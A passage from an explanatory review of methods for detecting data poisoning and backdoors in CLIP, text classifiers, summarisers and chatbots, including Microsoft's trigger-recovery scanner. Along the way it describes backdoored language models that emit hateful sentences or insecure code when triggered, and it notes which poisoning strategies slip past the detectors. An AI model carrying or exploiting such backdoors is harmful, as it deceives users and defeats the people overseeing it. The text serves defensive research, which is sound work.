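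Retraining also takes a lot of computation. Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 small networks for each of their settings. An image-caption model of the kind described below takes about 100 hours to train on one graphics processor, so training 100,000 of them would take about 10 million processor-hours. Finally, normal web data includes almost anything people put online. SCR needs about 30 clean references per class, but nobody knows how many it would take to represent the web.

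### Isolated points in image-caption data

CLIP is a widely used type of model that learns from images and their captions. One network turns the image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the caption. Training makes the lists more similar for matching pairs and less similar for mismatched ones. The model can then classify a photo by checking which of several captions, such as "a photo of a banana", has the list closest to the photo's.

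In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) poisoned CC3M, a public collection of about 3 million captioned web images. Only 2.3 million image-caption pairs remained because many links had expired. Poisoning 0.01% of these pairs (about 230), with a patch as the trigger, gave an attack success rate of 100%.

Their detector needs no clean examples:

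1. Train CLIP on the suspect data and compute a representation of every image.
2. Draw a random batch of, say, 1,024 images.
3. For each image q in the batch, find the distance d(q) to its k-th nearest neighbour, for instance the 16th.
4. Average the ratio d(q)/d(o) over q's k nearest neighbours o. A high average means that q lies in a sparser region than its neighbours do.

The random batches are essential. All 230 poisons share a trigger, so they lie close together, and in the full dataset each would have plenty of near neighbours. But a batch of 1,024 contains only 0.1 poisons on average, so a poison is usually the only one in its batch, and its 16th-nearest neighbour is a clean image far away.

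This method finds rare poisons more easily than common ones, whereas clustering methods such as Activation Clustering miss rare poisons. At a poisoning rate of 1.7%, a batch would contain about 17 poisons, enough for each to have 16 others nearby. Huang and colleagues report that detection still works at rates up to 10%, presumably with a larger k or smaller batches.

A refinement called DAO raises each distance ratio to the power of the local number of dimensions, because the number of points within a distance r grows like rⁿ in n dimensions. In ten dimensions, a distance ratio of 1.5 means the density differs by a factor of 58.

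The next table shows the area under the curve for DAO and three other detectors. It also shows the attack success rate before and after removing the 10% of pairs with the highest DAO scores and retraining.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Anti-Backdoor Learning | Cognitive Distillation | SafeCLIP | DAO | Attack success, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.01% | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.999 | 100% → 0% |
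| Patch, clean-label | 0.07% | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.971 | 95% → 0% |
| Colour filter | 0.1% | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.996 | 79% → 10% |
| Several triggers and targets | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.988 | 75% → 15% |
| One chosen image, no trigger | 0.01% | 0.55 | >0.999 | 0.82 | >0.999 | 100% → 0% |

Anti-Backdoor Learning ranks patch-poisoned examples worse than chance when applied to CLIP. The method relies on each example's loss, but CLIP's loss for an image-text pair also depends on the other pairs in the batch.

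In a dataset of 2.3 million pairs, many clean pairs can rank above the poisons even when the area under the ROC curve is 0.999. For the patch attack, the exact area is 0.9986, so about 3,200 clean pairs rank above a typical poison, 14 times the total number of poisons. Removing 10% of the data discards 230,000 pairs to get rid of 230 poisons, so at most one removed pair in 1,000 is a poison. For the patch attack, removing 1% was enough.

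This list is poorly suited to human inspection but works well for automatic removal. In the patch test, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 17.0% to 16.2%. One likely reason is that the highest-scoring examples include many useless images, such as placeholders for images that are no longer available, still paired with the original captions.

Detection takes 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs, compared with 4.1 hours for Anti-Backdoor Learning and 11.2 hours for Cognitive Distillation, which looks for the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output. The 15 minutes exclude training CLIP, which takes about 25 hours on the same four GPUs.

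Detection performance also depends on the image network, which was ResNet-50 in the results above. With ViT-B-16, another common design, DAO's area under the curve ranged from 0.71 to 0.98 over ten attacks. A defender can still clean the data with ResNet-50 and then train any other network on what remains.

### An accidental backdoor in CC3M

Huang and colleagues also ran the detector on the original CC3M, without adding any poison. The top-ranked images included near-identical pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These pictures appear 798 times and make up about 0.03% of the dataset, three times the poisoning rate that was enough for the patch attack.

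To check whether models had learned this as a backdoor, the researchers used optimisation to search for a small pattern that makes a model give a chosen answer. They recovered a cake-like pattern from their own model and from a public OpenCLIP model trained on CC12M, a larger collection from the same family. When pasted onto ImageNet test photos, the patterns changed the answer to the cake caption 92% and 99% of the time.

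An optimiser can sometimes find patterns that fool an ordinary model, so the success rates alone are weak evidence, and the resemblance to the cake is stronger. The detector that found these pictures was built for attacks, but as far as anyone knows nobody planted them, so they are another systematic error like the PASCAL VOC source tag.

### Filtering text before training

Text classifiers do have class labels, so some of the methods for images carry over. CUBE (2022) trains a classifier on the suspect text, clusters its representations, and retrains without the examples it judges to be poisoned. The method requires training twice, and the first classifier learns the backdoor.

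Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *PKAD*, avoid the first training run by using a language model that has never seen the suspect data. Their method needs no clean examples:

1. Run every text through the language model Gemma-7b and record its representation at each layer. Choose the layer where the classes lie furthest apart.
2. Measure the distance from each text to the centre of every class, scaled by how much that class varies. If the nearest class isn't the labelled one, the example is a mismatch. The size of the mismatch is the distance to the labelled class minus the distance to the nearest class.
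3. Mark the largest mismatches as probably poisoned and the examples without a mismatch as clean. Leave the rest undecided.
4. Find a linear boundary that separates the poisoned group from the clean group, and apply it to the whole dataset to get a new poisoned group. Repeat until the group stops changing.

Step 2 resembles the decoupled training defence for images. Gemma has not learned to associate the trigger with "World news", so it still treats a sports story containing the trigger as sports, which conflicts with the story's label. Gemma also misplaces some clean texts. Step 4 helps distinguish these from the poisons, because the poisons share a trigger while ordinary mistakes have little in common.

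The table shows results on AG News, a set of news stories in four classes, with 2% of the data poisoned. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall (the true positive rate).

| What the attack changes | F1, CUBE | F1, PKAD | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CUBE | Attack success, PKAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserts a word | 0.55 | 0.98 | 100% | 7% | 0% |
| Inserts a sentence | 0.87 | 1.00 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
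| Sentence structure | 0.59 | 1.00 | 100% | 16% | 0% |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.82 | 74% | 24% | 3% |

CUBE also discarded so much clean data that accuracy fell from 95% to as low as 79%, while PKAD kept it at about 95%. On TREC, a dataset of questions, CUBE found almost none of the poisoned examples, while PKAD found almost all of them. The attack success rates on TREC are all multiples of 10%, so they may come from as few as ten test questions, but the F1 scores don't have this problem.

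PKAD assumes that poisoned examples have wrong labels. Chen and colleagues say that clean-label attacks are outside its scope, since step 2 would find no mismatch. The method also needs class labels, which most chatbot training data doesn't have.

### Influence on summaries

Training examples for models that write free text have no class labels that could be wrong. Thota and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, study trigger-free attacks on models that summarise documents. The poisoned summaries reverse a document's sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or introduce a demographic bias, and the model learns to do the same in its summaries generally.

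The detector first fine-tunes a model on the suspect pairs. It then estimates each pair's influence, meaning how much the model's loss on a clean document would change if that pair counted slightly more in training. For a training pair i and a clean document t, this is

−∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(i),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. H is far too large to invert for a language model, so the method uses a fast approximation. It averages the influence over 1,000 clean documents and keeps the 20% of pairs with the largest values, positive or negative.

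Classifiers then check these candidates. One compares the sentiment of the document and the summary, while others test for toxic language, factual disagreement and unequal treatment of demographic groups. The detector flags a pair if it fails any check.

With 10% of the data poisoned, precision was between 86% and 96% across nine models and four kinds of attack, and reported recall was between 84% and 94%. The recall figures are puzzling because the first stage kept only 71% to 86% of the poisons, and the classifiers can't recover the ones it missed. If recall counts only the poisons that reached the second stage, the whole detector finds about 60% to 80% of them all.

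Much of the detection also depends on the classifiers. If the first stage keeps 80% of the poisons in 20% of the data, the poisoned share rises from 10% in the full dataset to 40% among the candidates. The classifiers still have to raise it to about 90%.

Each of them is designed to detect a kind of damage that somebody expected, so the method's user needs a fairly good idea of the attack, as well as the model's weights and the 1,000 clean documents. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poisoned examples evenly across high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90% to 74%.

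They recommend unlearning the flagged pairs instead of retraining, much as Anti-Backdoor Learning does. Unlearning removed the bad behaviour in 85% of cases and took 14 minutes on average. Retraining without the flagged pairs removed all of it and took 18 minutes, which seems worth the extra four minutes. For the larger language models, however, retraining took several hours and unlearning took about eight minutes.

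### Poisons that read like ordinary data

Many companies fine-tune chatbots on instruction-response pairs that users contribute. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) tested four filters on a set of 5,040 ordinary mathematics pairs and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned pairs were fluent, harmless-looking and on topic.

Three of the filters were text anomaly detectors, each run on the instructions alone, the responses alone and both together. The fourth was a language model that judged whether each pair was relevant, responsive, safe and free of private information. The table gives the best result for each filter.

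| Filter | Text examined | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVDD | Responses | 0.369 | 0.388 | 0.378 |
| DATE | Instructions | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.038 |
| SIK | Responses | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Language-model judge | Both | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.024 |

Only CVDD, which learns what normal text looks like, did clearly better than chance. The judge's figures imply that it flagged around 240 pairs to catch four poisoned ones, a precision of about 0.02. Flagging pairs at random would do slightly better on average, since 1.9% of the pairs were poisoned. In five of the nine anomaly-detector tests, the detector found no poisoned pairs.

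CVDD's result is also slightly inflated, because Furukawa and Oprea set the anomaly detectors to flag 2% of the data, which is about the true poisoning rate. On the other hand, they removed duplicate texts before running the detectors, so the test doesn't show whether repetition would have helped identify poisoned examples.

All four filters assess the content of each pair, and nothing was wrong with the content of these pairs. Detectors that train a model on the data and examine representations or influence might do better, but the test didn't include them. Thota and Nilizadeh's second stage probably wouldn't help, because its classifiers look for offensive, biased or false content.

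### Recovering poisoned text from the model

People who download a language model usually can't inspect its training data. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner from Microsoft that tries to recover the poisoned text from the model. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise some training examples, and backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned ones especially well.

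The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different settings for how it chooses the next token. The model often produces something close to a training example.
2. Group similar outputs, find the strings that keep recurring, and take those from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidate triggers of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, score how much the model reacts as if it had seen a trigger, and keep the best ten.
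4. Test each of the ten on further prompts to see whether it really changes the model's behaviour.

The score in step 3 combines three signals. Language models use attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. When a trigger comes before a prompt, the prompt's tokens give it very little attention, as if the model handled the two separately. The model's next token also becomes more predictable, which lowers the entropy of its output. Finally, the answer it would normally have given becomes unlikely. For a candidate x, the scanner minimises

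γ · (attention from prompt to x) + δ · (entropy of the output) + ζ · (log-probability of the normal answer),

averaged over the prompts, with fixed weights γ, δ and ζ.

The candidate doesn't have to match the trigger exactly. In the smallest model family, with 270 million parameters, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that repeat a fixed hateful sentence after the trigger, and five of the six that write insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. In most of the misses, the recurring strings didn't include the trigger or the trigger didn't rank in the top ten.

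It also did better than two earlier scanners. On a family of models with 8 billion parameters, it caught 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan, even though the researchers told ICLScan exactly what the backdoored models would say.

If the scanner recovers a trigger, the owner of the training data can search the data for that string. This takes far less compute than scoring every document, and it should produce few false positives if the string is unusual.

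### How far memorisation goes

The test models were unusually likely to memorise their poisons. For the fixed-sentence backdoor, half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples were poisoned, a far higher proportion than 250 documents scattered through billions of tokens. The paper doesn't test whether a model still leaks its poisons after pretraining on such sparsely poisoned data and several further stages of clean training.

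Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested whether a backdoored model of their own had memorised its poisons. Only about 5% of its fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, and they found only weak evidence of memorisation. This is consistent with poisons leaking less when they make up a smaller share of the training data, but it doesn't prove it.

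Using the scanner also requires more knowledge of the attack than its description suggests. Step 4 measures either how similar the answers become or how often the code is insecure, and step 3 uses different weights for each. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to try several such measures, and would miss a backdoor that none of them covers.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a model that is only available through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

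Triggers defined by meaning are harder to detect because there may be no fixed string to recover. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to copy the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. One of their backdoors makes the model quote Voldemort when a user gushes about Harry Potter. The copy never learns this behaviour because ordinary prompts rarely trigger it.

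For the four backdoors the researchers built themselves, the difference on prompts containing the trigger was 7 to 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. For near misses, such as a neutral question about Harry Potter, it was only 0.5 to 3.7 standard deviations above. A defender who doesn't know the trigger will mostly have near misses to work with, so the signal in practice is much weaker than the largest of these differences.

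Other researchers try to work backwards from the bad behaviour to its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows what the backdoor does and looked for the situation that sets it off. Their methods recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.
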